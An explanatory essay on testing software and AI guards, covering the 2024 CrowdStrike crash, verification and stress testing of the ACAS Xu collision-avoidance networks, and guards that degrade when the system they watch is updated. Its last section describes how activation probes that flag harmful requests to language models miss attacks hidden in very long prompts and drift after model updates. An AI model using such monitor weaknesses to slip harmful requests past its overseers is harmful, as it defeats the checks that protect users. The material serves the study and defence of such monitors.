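In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a format for detecting attacks that use named pipes, a Windows mechanism that programs use to exchange data. The format's definition declared 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The validator checked rules against the definition, so it accepted rules that used all 21.

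CrowdStrike lists this as a logic error in the validator, but even a flawless comparison would have passed the file that caused the crash, because the file matched its definition. The validator's weakness was that nothing checked the definition against what the sensor actually did. The definition correctly described the intended design, and CrowdStrike later repaired the sensor by making it supply the 21st input.

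The dates come from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The new sensor, version 7.11, became generally available on 28 February. On 5 March the format passed a stress test and CrowdStrike released the first rule that used it. It released three more between 8 and 24 April. All four had a wildcard for the 21st input, so the interpreter never looked for the missing value. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern for that input.

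The exposure time was therefore 142 days, from 28 February to 19 July. Rules in the new format were in use for 136 of those days. The interpreter also did not check the length of its input list. This second fault may be older, because it does no harm as long as every format supplies as many inputs as it declares.

### How the computers crashed

The sensor gives the interpreter a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input. At the next named-pipe event after the update arrived, the interpreter tried to fetch a 21st address. It read the eight bytes after the list and treated them as an address. The code checked that this value was not zero, but never compared the requested position with the length of the list. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the value pointed to no valid memory, and Windows halted when the sensor tried to read from it.

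Restarting did not solve the problem, because the faulty file was on the disk and the sensor loads early in start-up. At first, technicians had to visit each machine and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and computers that came online later were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some emergency call centres stopped working.

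### Why repeating the tests would not have helped

CrowdStrike's automated tests of the new format used 12 fixed cases. An engineer had chosen the rule data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time, so these cases could never have triggered the fault, however often they were run. By contrast, a randomly timed test of the Therac-25 had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with the counter overflow that made the software skip a safety check.

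The other tests varied conditions that did not expose the fault. The stress test covered several operating systems and workloads, but it used a rule designed to match any value. CrowdStrike's internal tests of each sensor release included fault injection and fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs, but they evidently never put a specific pattern in the 21st field. Microsoft's certification tests came last and ran the sensors with whatever rule files were current at the time. CrowdStrike cites the success of the four rules released in March and April as one reason it trusted the July update. Those rules ran on customers' computers for months, but all that use repeatedly tested the 21st field under only one condition.

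Line coverage, the share of program lines that have run at least once during testing, might not have revealed the gap either. The function that fetches an input takes the field's position as a parameter, so its lines would have counted as tested if any test had a specific pattern in one of the first 20 fields.

The validator's long record was also weak evidence that it would reject a bad file, because accepting good files, however many, does not test that. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2024, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that the validator had been in place for over a decade. At 10 to 12 updates a day, that is roughly 40,000 updates. Representative Gimenez asked whether the company had ever tried an out-of-range rule and seen the validator catch it. Meyers replied only that the validators were meant to prevent such rules.

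The record does put a limit on how often engineers wrote a harmful file that the validator then passed. If updates are independent and conditions stay the same, 40,000 updates without a serious failure support a failure rate of at most about 0.0001 per update, at 99% confidence. With some 4,000 updates a year, that still allows a serious failure roughly every two years.

### Tests that would have found the fault

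The simplest method compares the code with the interface definition before the program runs. CrowdStrike wrote such a check on the day of the crash and put it into production on 27 July. It stops the build if the two disagree on the number of inputs. The check needs no test data, and it confirmed that no other format had the same mismatch. But it would miss two inputs in the wrong order, because it compares only the number of inputs. Generating the code and the definition from one source would prevent both kinds of mismatch, although the source could still be wrong.

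Varied test data would also have exposed the fault. With 21 fields, 21 tests could have put a specific pattern in each field once, and the test for the 21st field would have triggered the faulty read. Random choice would have done nearly as well. If a coin toss had decided whether the 21st field held a wildcard in each of the 12 cases, the chance of getting 12 wildcards and missing the fault would have been 1 in 4,096. Random tests do much worse when a fault needs a rare combination. If a crash requires particular values in three fields, and the generator picks each value once in a hundred tries, only one random rule in a million will trigger it.

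These tests must run the real interpreter with the inputs that the sensor supplies in practice. CrowdStrike had instead relied on the validator to check each new rule, but the validator was built on the same mistaken assumption that the sensor would provide 21 inputs.

Testers can check the validator itself with deliberately broken files, but the choice of files matters. A tester who worked from the definition would probably have written a rule with 22 fields, which the validator would have rejected, so the test would have passed with the fault still in place. The file that exposed the fault had 21 fields, which the definition allowed. To find such a file, testers could generate many files, run each one through both the validator and the interpreter, and look for any that the validator accepts but that crash the interpreter. This method uses the interpreter's behaviour as the oracle, so testers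 don't have to guess in advance which files are bad.

### What a small first release can catch

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines, watches them, and then moves on to larger groups. CrowdStrike already released the sensor's code this way, starting with its own computers and then early adopters, but it sent rule files to all customers at once. Meyers told the House hearing that the company had not treated these files as code because they contained only configuration information.

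Suppose a fault strikes a share *p* of machines, and the first stage contains *n* machines chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives this chance for three first-stage sizes, and the expected number of failures if the update then reached 8.5 million machines.

| Share of machines the fault strikes | 10 machines | 1,000 machines | 100,000 machines | Expected failures among 8.5 million |
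|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7,650,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 85,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 850 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 9 |

For the July update, *p* was probably close to one. Any affected sensor would try to read the missing input at its next named-pipe event, and the read was harmless only if the bytes after the list were zero or formed a valid address. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 7,000 flights, alleges in a lawsuit that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge let much of the suit proceed. She did not rule on whether the allegation was true, but the crash mechanism makes it plausible.

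Staged release works well for catching crashes, because a crash that goes undetected in a large first stage is likely to affect few machines later. This depends on the first-stage machines resembling the rest. If they all share a setting that prevents the fault, *p* is zero for that group, whatever its size.

A staged release also has to trigger a fault to reveal it. Sensor 7.11 went through a staged release with the mismatch already in its code, but nothing happened because no rule used the 21st input yet. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes Google's incident report on a similar outage, in which faulty code passed a region-by-region release because only a later policy change would make it run. In both cases, the later change that activated the fault needed a staged release too.

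A missed attack is harder to notice than a crash. In its new staged releases, CrowdStrike looks for crashes, slow performance and sudden rises in false alarms. A rule that fails to detect its target causes none of these, so it could pass every stage and stay broken on every machine. To find it, engineers need to run a known, harmless test attack and, ideally, follow it from detection to the final block. Such a test input is called a canary, a word that release engineers also use for the first small group of machines to receive an update.

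Releasing updates in stages also delays protection for some customers. If each of three stages lasts a day, the last customers receive a new rule two days after the first customers do, when 20 to 24 newer updates are already on their way. Meyers acknowledged that customers who delay updates have less current protection. He also said that CrowdStrike could not override their choice, even for an urgent threat.

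### The repairs and what is known about them

CrowdStrike added the missing length check to the interpreter on 25 July 2024 and planned to make it available for all affected sensor versions by 9 August. This check protects the computer even when a bad file passes every other check. But if the interpreter skips a rule it cannot evaluate, the computer keeps running while the sensor no longer checks for the attack that rule covers. This failure could go unnoticed, so the sensor needs to report the skipped rule.

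The company also changed the validator to allow only wildcards in the 21st field, and scheduled a more general check for 19 August. It created tests with a non-wildcard pattern in every field of every existing format, began testing each new rule before release, and finished fuzzing the named-pipe format. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told Congress that rule files now went out in stages and that customers had more control over when they received them.

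Staged release was not new to the industry. Representative Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had begun releasing updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed computers in 2007. Meyers said he did not believe treating rule files as code was an industry standard.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the company had automated its staged releases and enabled the sensor to detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. Customers could also lock their machines to a particular version of the rules. Public evidence about how well these measures work comes mostly from CrowdStrike itself. The company hired two outside firms in 2024 to review the sensor's code and reported a year later that outside reviews were continuing, but it gave no findings from them.

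## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance, tested by proof and by search

CrowdStrike's rule format had 21 fields, so 21 well-chosen tests could have exposed its fault. Many guards can't be checked with such a short list of tests. An aircraft's collision avoidance system, for example, reads distances, angles and speeds, which vary continuously, and it may fail only within a narrow range of these values. Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that no input in a given range produces a wrong response. They have also built algorithms that search for failures by steering simulated flights towards a collision.

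### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The rules in TCAS had become too complex to adapt easily, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). Its successor, ACAS X, relies on tables. Engineers model how aircraft move and assign penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then scores every possible action in every situation on a grid.

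ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. It chooses the advisory using seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

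Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimate in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table, a grid over seven inputs, would take hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version with 120 million grid points and five scores at each point still took over 2 GB. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different action from the table in over 6% of states. A neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers fitted to the table, needed only 2.4 MB.

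The network did not reproduce the table perfectly. Ordinary training minimises the average error in the scores, but when two advisories have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their ranking. In one comparison, a network trained this way matched the table's turning advisories 72 to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90 to 94% by penalising errors more heavily when they could change the ranking. In simulation, the network did better than the table on most measures, probably because it smoothed out the jumps between grid points.

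To save computing time, the researchers later replaced the single network with 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 units in six layers of 50, with about 13,300 adjustable numbers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks as an early prototype and a potential replacement for the table. Because they are a research model, a fault in them is not evidence of a fault in any system in service.

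### How Reluplex proves a property

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks, which could still give a wrong advisory on an input between the tested ones. They wrote a program, Reluplex, that can determine whether a property holds for every input in a range.

Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a rectified linear (ReLU) function, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is therefore either on or off. If the state of all 300 units were known, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations and inequalities, and the standard simplex algorithm could determine whether they have a solution. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

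To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If none exists, the property holds for the whole input range. Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of on and off units by treating each unit's input and output as separate variables, which can be temporarily inconsistent. It corrects the inconsistencies one by one and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when repeated corrections don't resolve them.

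A toy network similar to one in the paper shows the steps. It has one input *x* and two units. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs to give *y*. Can *y* be at least 0.5 when *x* lies between 0 and 1?

1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. Since *y* is too small, it raises *y* to 0.5, and raises the first unit's output to 0.5 to make the sum correct.
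2. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5, so *x* must also be 0.5.
3. The second unit's input becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be for a negative input. Everything agrees, and *x* = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex can also check whether *y* can exceed 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the first unit's input is never negative and the second's is never positive. These bounds alone make *y* equal to *x*, so *y* cannot exceed 1. Reluplex would report that no solution exists, which proves the property, again without splitting into cases.

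In a large network, some guesses are unavoidable. When Reluplex had corrected the same unit five times, it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Each split tightened the bounds on other units, and after splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off. However, Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

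### What the solver proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all 45. Five of them illustrate the range of results:

| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
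| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |

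Reluplex checked 171 combinations of property and network across all ten properties. It proved that the property held for 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. The recorded computing time adds up to about ten days.

The counterexample for the last property in the table was a real fault, an input on which the network's output differed from that of the original lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the network's adjustable numbers, so any proofs about the old version would have to be repeated.

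Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory. Proof time depended heavily on the range of changes allowed. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest range and about four hours for a range ten times as wide. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

### When the property is the wrong one

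The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided this was acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks.

An error in the other direction is more dangerous, because a successful proof gives nobody a reason to look again. The third property sounds like a guarantee against head-on collisions, but its formal definition covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by about 22 feet in that time, and a near mid-air collision usually means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.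 The proof does rule out an absurd response, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory could prevent the near-collision by then.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Even a useful property of this kind covers only a single advisory. An encounter can last more than two minutes, with a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes the situation the network faces when it chooses the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses whole encounters. It assumes perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Real conditions are harder, so a system should at least be safe under these.

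They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Then they ran the networks on those earlier positions to check whether the networks would have given the advisory that led to the near-collision. They repeated this second by second until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the distance at which the system starts to operate. In the second case, they had a complete path from a safe start to a near-collision.

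Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid to keep the number of possible network inputs finite, then replayed each path on the original networks without rounding. The search usually found near-collisions within a minute of computing time. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's measured direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

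Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove that the rounded system was safe, and the proof took 32 minutes. It applies only if the rounding becomes part of the system, since the original networks could still fail between the grid points. They also found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

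For comparison, they simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in earlier evaluations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the altitude difference changing, the average was 0.07, so a single batch had about a 7% chance of containing any. The backward search had found the failure with the aircraft flying at 964 feet per second. In 150 million random runs with changing altitude, no near-collision occurred above 343 feet per second, so a tester relying on those runs could have wrongly concluded that higher speeds were safe.

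### Rounding errors and the state of network verification

Another weakness of the proofs is rounding error. The order in which real numbers are added doesn't affect the sum, but a computer rounds after each step, so the order can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft, and the verifier can also make rounding errors.

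Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It corrected itself when the accumulated error exceeded one millionth, which Katz and colleagues say increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding errors can be exploited in practice. They built an efficient search for inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about a trained network, and constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong answers.

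Verifiers have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on problems that still included the ACAS Xu networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. Its developers say it supports many types of network, including transformers. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, claim that their tool accounts for rounding errors. To reflect the damage a false proof can do, the scoring gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a working counterexample, so a false proof can go unpenalised if no other tool refutes it.

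Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Work on Reluplex continues, with *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extending it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Size is the main obstacle. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note that formal methods can handle either a limited number of units or a limited number of changing inputs. They also doubt that Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a possibly perfect backup, made for simple reactor protection, applies to learned systems, because failures in those are too easy to find. The ACAS Xu networks are an unusually favourable case because they have five inputs whose meaning and limits are well known.

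### Searching for the most probable collision

Proof is even harder when the system includes trackers, coordination messages and pilots. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS Xa using a search that needs only a simulator. ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, gives vertical advisories and uses tables, so these results concern a different system from the 45 networks.

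With enough freedom, a search can nearly always produce a collision, for instance by making one pilot dive at the other at the last moment. Such cases tell a designer little. Adaptive stress testing looks for the *most probable* path to a failure. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the simulation at time *t*, and *x*ₜ the random events of that second, here the pilots' own manoeuvres. The aim is to

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the path ends in a near-collision

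where *p* comes from a statistical model of how pilots fly, based on radar data. A learning algorithm chooses the events and receives a reward of log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) at each step. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a higher total means a more probable path. At the end, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus for a near-collision, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The penalty makes a near miss score better than a wide one, so the algorithm can improve before it has found any failure.

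The FAA had supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state Lee and colleagues could not read, so they controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. The same sequence of seeds (starting numbers for the generator) reproduces the same flight, so the algorithm could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds and try a different continuation. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the same approach for encounters with two or three aircraft.

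Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent what was now the lower aircraft up towards the other. Of 100 three-aircraft encounters, 25 ended in near-collisions. Some of these shared a cause in the system's design. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same target climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

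Random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time. But the 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions came from a model of encounters that were likely to end badly, and the algorithm then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to make a near-collision more likely. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, because either no near-collision was possible from that starting position or the algorithm missed it.

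The ranking of failures is only as accurate as the pilot model. In some paths, pilots flew against their instructions before obeying them, which real pilots rarely do. The simulator also left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues judged some of the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer in reality than in the model.

The researchers also searched for encounters that ended in a near-collision with either ACAS X or TCAS, but not both. In one large set of simulated encounters, ACAS X had reduced the risk by about a fifth compared with TCAS, but an average can hide cases in which the new system does worse. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the 28 involved fast climbs or descents, where ACAS X alerted too late. Its designers had made it wait longer to avoid unnecessary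 alerts, so making it warn earlier would have brought back some of those alerts.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) describes three goals for such testing: finding any failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating how probable failure is. Stanford and NASA researchers surveyed nine available tools, and only two went beyond the first goal. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, but a designer deciding whether a system is safe enough also needs an estimate of how probable failure is.

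Plain simulation can estimate how often failures occur, but slowly. If a failure occurs once in a million encounters, a tester needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free reactor tests. Estimating its frequency with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a path *x* under realistic conditions and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. After *n* altered runs, the estimated failure probability is

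*P* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if run *i* ended in failure and 0 otherwise. If the altered simulation makes a failure a thousand times more frequent, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as every realistic failure remains possible in the altered simulation.

For example, suppose that in each second a pilot descends with probability 0.1, climbs with probability 0.1 and otherwise flies level, and that a collision requires six descents in a row. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the tester raises the probability of a descent to 0.8, about 26% of six-second runs end in a collision, and the tester weights each collision by (0.1/0.8)⁶, or about 0.0000038. A thousand runs then give an estimate close to one in a million, with a typical error of about 5%. Plain simulation would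 need roughly 355 million runs to reach the same error.

The method can also fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose that six climbs in a row cause a collision too, so the true probability is two in a million, and that the tester has lowered the probability of a climb to 0.02. The chance of seeing the second kind of collision in a thousand runs is then about one in 16 million. The tester will almost certainly report one in a million, half the true value, and the results will look precise. If the second kind did occur in a run, it would be given a weight of 5⁶ = 15,625 and push the estimated probability above 15, which is impossible. Testers can first search for different kinds of failure, for instance with adaptive stress testing, and then choose an altered simulation that covers all the known ones, but the estimate can still miss unknown kinds.

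More sampling can't correct a wrong model of pilots or sensors, so developers also compare their simulators with real flights. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the ACAS Xa team conducted two major flight tests with scripted encounters during development. ACAS Xa then flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation. Flights on that scale can show whether real pilots respond more slowly than simulated ones, but they are far too few to measure the rate of a failure that occurs once in a million encounters.

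## Guards left unchanged while the system they watch is updated

When engineers retrain a collision-avoidance network, they know they have to repeat any proofs about the old version. But nothing prompts them to retest a separate guard. Its code, hardware and test record have not changed, so people easily assume that it still works as well. Two experiments show how this assumption can fail. In one, as a simulated car's driving software improved, the crashes it still caused became harder for an unchanged braking monitor to prevent. In the other, researchers replaced a language model but kept the classifier that read its internal state, and the classifier's false-alarm rate rose as much as fifteenfold.

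### A learned driver and a fixed braking monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car in a realistic town using the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and they saved copies of the network at five stages of its training. The guard was a conventional program that stayed the same throughout. It compared successive scans from a lidar (a laser range sensor), calculated how fast the car was approaching any obstacle ahead, and braked when the car came too close. The network used different sensors, so a fault in one set would not affect both the network and the guard.

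At each stage, the network drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random seeds for each combination. A trip ended at the first crash or at the destination.

To measure guard coverage, the researchers had to find out which of these crashes the guard would have prevented. They couldn't repeat the trip with the guard switched on, because a single false alarm might delay the car by a few seconds, so that it never met the hazard at the next junction. The trip would then look like a success for the guard, even though the guard had no hazard to respond to.

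Terrosi and colleagues therefore recorded every action the network took on a trip without the guard. They then replayed the same actions with the guard running but its brakes disabled, and enabled the brakes only two seconds before the recorded crash. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in two seconds. They counted an intervention as successful if the car avoided the collision, and defined guard coverage as the number of successful interventions divided by the number of crashes without the guard.

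The results for traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the guard | Guard coverage | Crashes per km with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.2784 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.2204 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.2133 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.2040 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the network's own crash rate fell by 26%. But with the guard in place, the car crashed 18% more often.

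### How a safer driver made a less safe car

The last column of the table is the crash rate without the guard multiplied by the share of crashes that the guard missed. Between the second and fifth stages, the network mostly learned to avoid situations that the guard would have handled. Crashes that the guard could prevent fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per km, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

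An invented example separates the two changes. Suppose a guard prevents 90% of collisions with vehicles ahead but only 20% of collisions with vehicles coming from the side. The table counts hazards over some fixed distance:

| Version of the driver | Hazards ahead | Hazards from the side | Guard coverage | Crashes with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Fewer hazards ahead | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
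| Fewer ahead, more from the side | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

In the second row, coverage falls but the car is safer, because the driver has stopped causing hazards that the guard usually handled. In the third row, the driver causes only half as many hazards as the original driver, yet the car crashes more often. This can happen only if the kind of hazard that the guard handles badly becomes more common. Terrosi and colleagues do not break down their crashes by type, so it is unclear which hazards increased in their simulation. The network may have learned a bolder manoeuvre, or become worse at one situation while improving at others.

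A manufacturer that measures guard coverage once and then tests only the driving software after each update can underestimate the risk of a crash. Terrosi and colleagues multiplied the driving software's crash rate at the fifth stage by the share of crashes the guard missed at the second stage. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, this gave 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the real figure of 0.174. A guard with 75% coverage on one mix of demands may have different coverage on another. Littlewood and Rushby could multiply their two probabilities for a reactor because a perfect backup works whatever the mix.

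The evidence for the rise itself is moderate. At each stage, the system drove 600 trips at each level of traffic, with at most one crash per trip, so the figures of 0.1725 and 0.204 are based on at most 150 and 240 unprevented crashes. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in ten. However, the crash rate with the guard also rose between these two stages at the other three levels of traffic, so chance is a less likely explanation.

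Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles, because their car was immature and, even at its best, unrealistically dangerous. They say the result proves that such reversals can happen, but does not show whether they are common or rare.

The guard also could not cause an accident in the replay, whereas a real car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. In the traffic shown above, false alarms occurred in 0.4% of time steps at the first stage and 0.8% at the fifth. At ten steps per second, 0.8% is nearly five false alarms a minute.

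The study concludes that developers need to test the driver and guard together after every change to the driver. This takes much more work than testing each alone, especially if the developer retrains the driver often.

### Probes that read a language model's activations

In the car, the guard's sensor worked as before, and only the mix of hazards changed. An update can also change the signal the guard reads. This is a particular risk for probes, guards that AI companies use to detect harmful requests.

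A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Developers choose the weights using prompts labelled harmful or benign. The probe flags any prompt whose score reaches a set threshold.

Google DeepMind has developed probes for its Gemini language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds little work because it reads activations the model already computes. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to check each prompt. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as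 heavily as a missed attack when choosing the threshold. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues found that a probe can fail when the prompts change, even if the model stays the same. One probe averaged its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. After training on short prompts, it missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts, where hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. Replacing the overall average with the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens reduced the misses on long prompts to 3%.

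Relying on the highest scores can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more tokens that might score high by chance. One design of this kind flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. The researchers got their lowest error rates by sending the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model, though the margins of error were wide.

These probes had to handle new prompts. If a company replaces the model itself, even the old prompts produce different activations, and the probe still applies its old weights to them.

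### Why a good ranking does not protect the threshold

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with two open models and probes for four tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or personal data. Duan judged each probe mainly by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

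Duan called a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 a big drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 unusable. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused a big drop in about 2% of cases and made no probe unusable. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small set of examples, caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and made about one probe in seven unusable. Probes for personal data were affected most. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the activations but the old probes no longer detected it.

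AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC does not change, but some benign prompts may now cross the threshold.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. Suppose that harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3. The table shows what happens if an update moves all scores, benign and harmful, by 0.8 standard deviations while the threshold stays at 2.326:

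| Change in all scores | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 0.8 | 6.3% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Down by 0.8 | 0.09% | 45% | 0.983 |

After the upward shift, a benign prompt reaches the threshold if its old score was at least 2.326 − 0.8 = 1.526, and about 6.3% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The downward shift reduces false alarms but makes the guard miss more than half of all harmful prompts. The AUROC is the same in all three rows, so an engineer who checked only that would miss both shifts.

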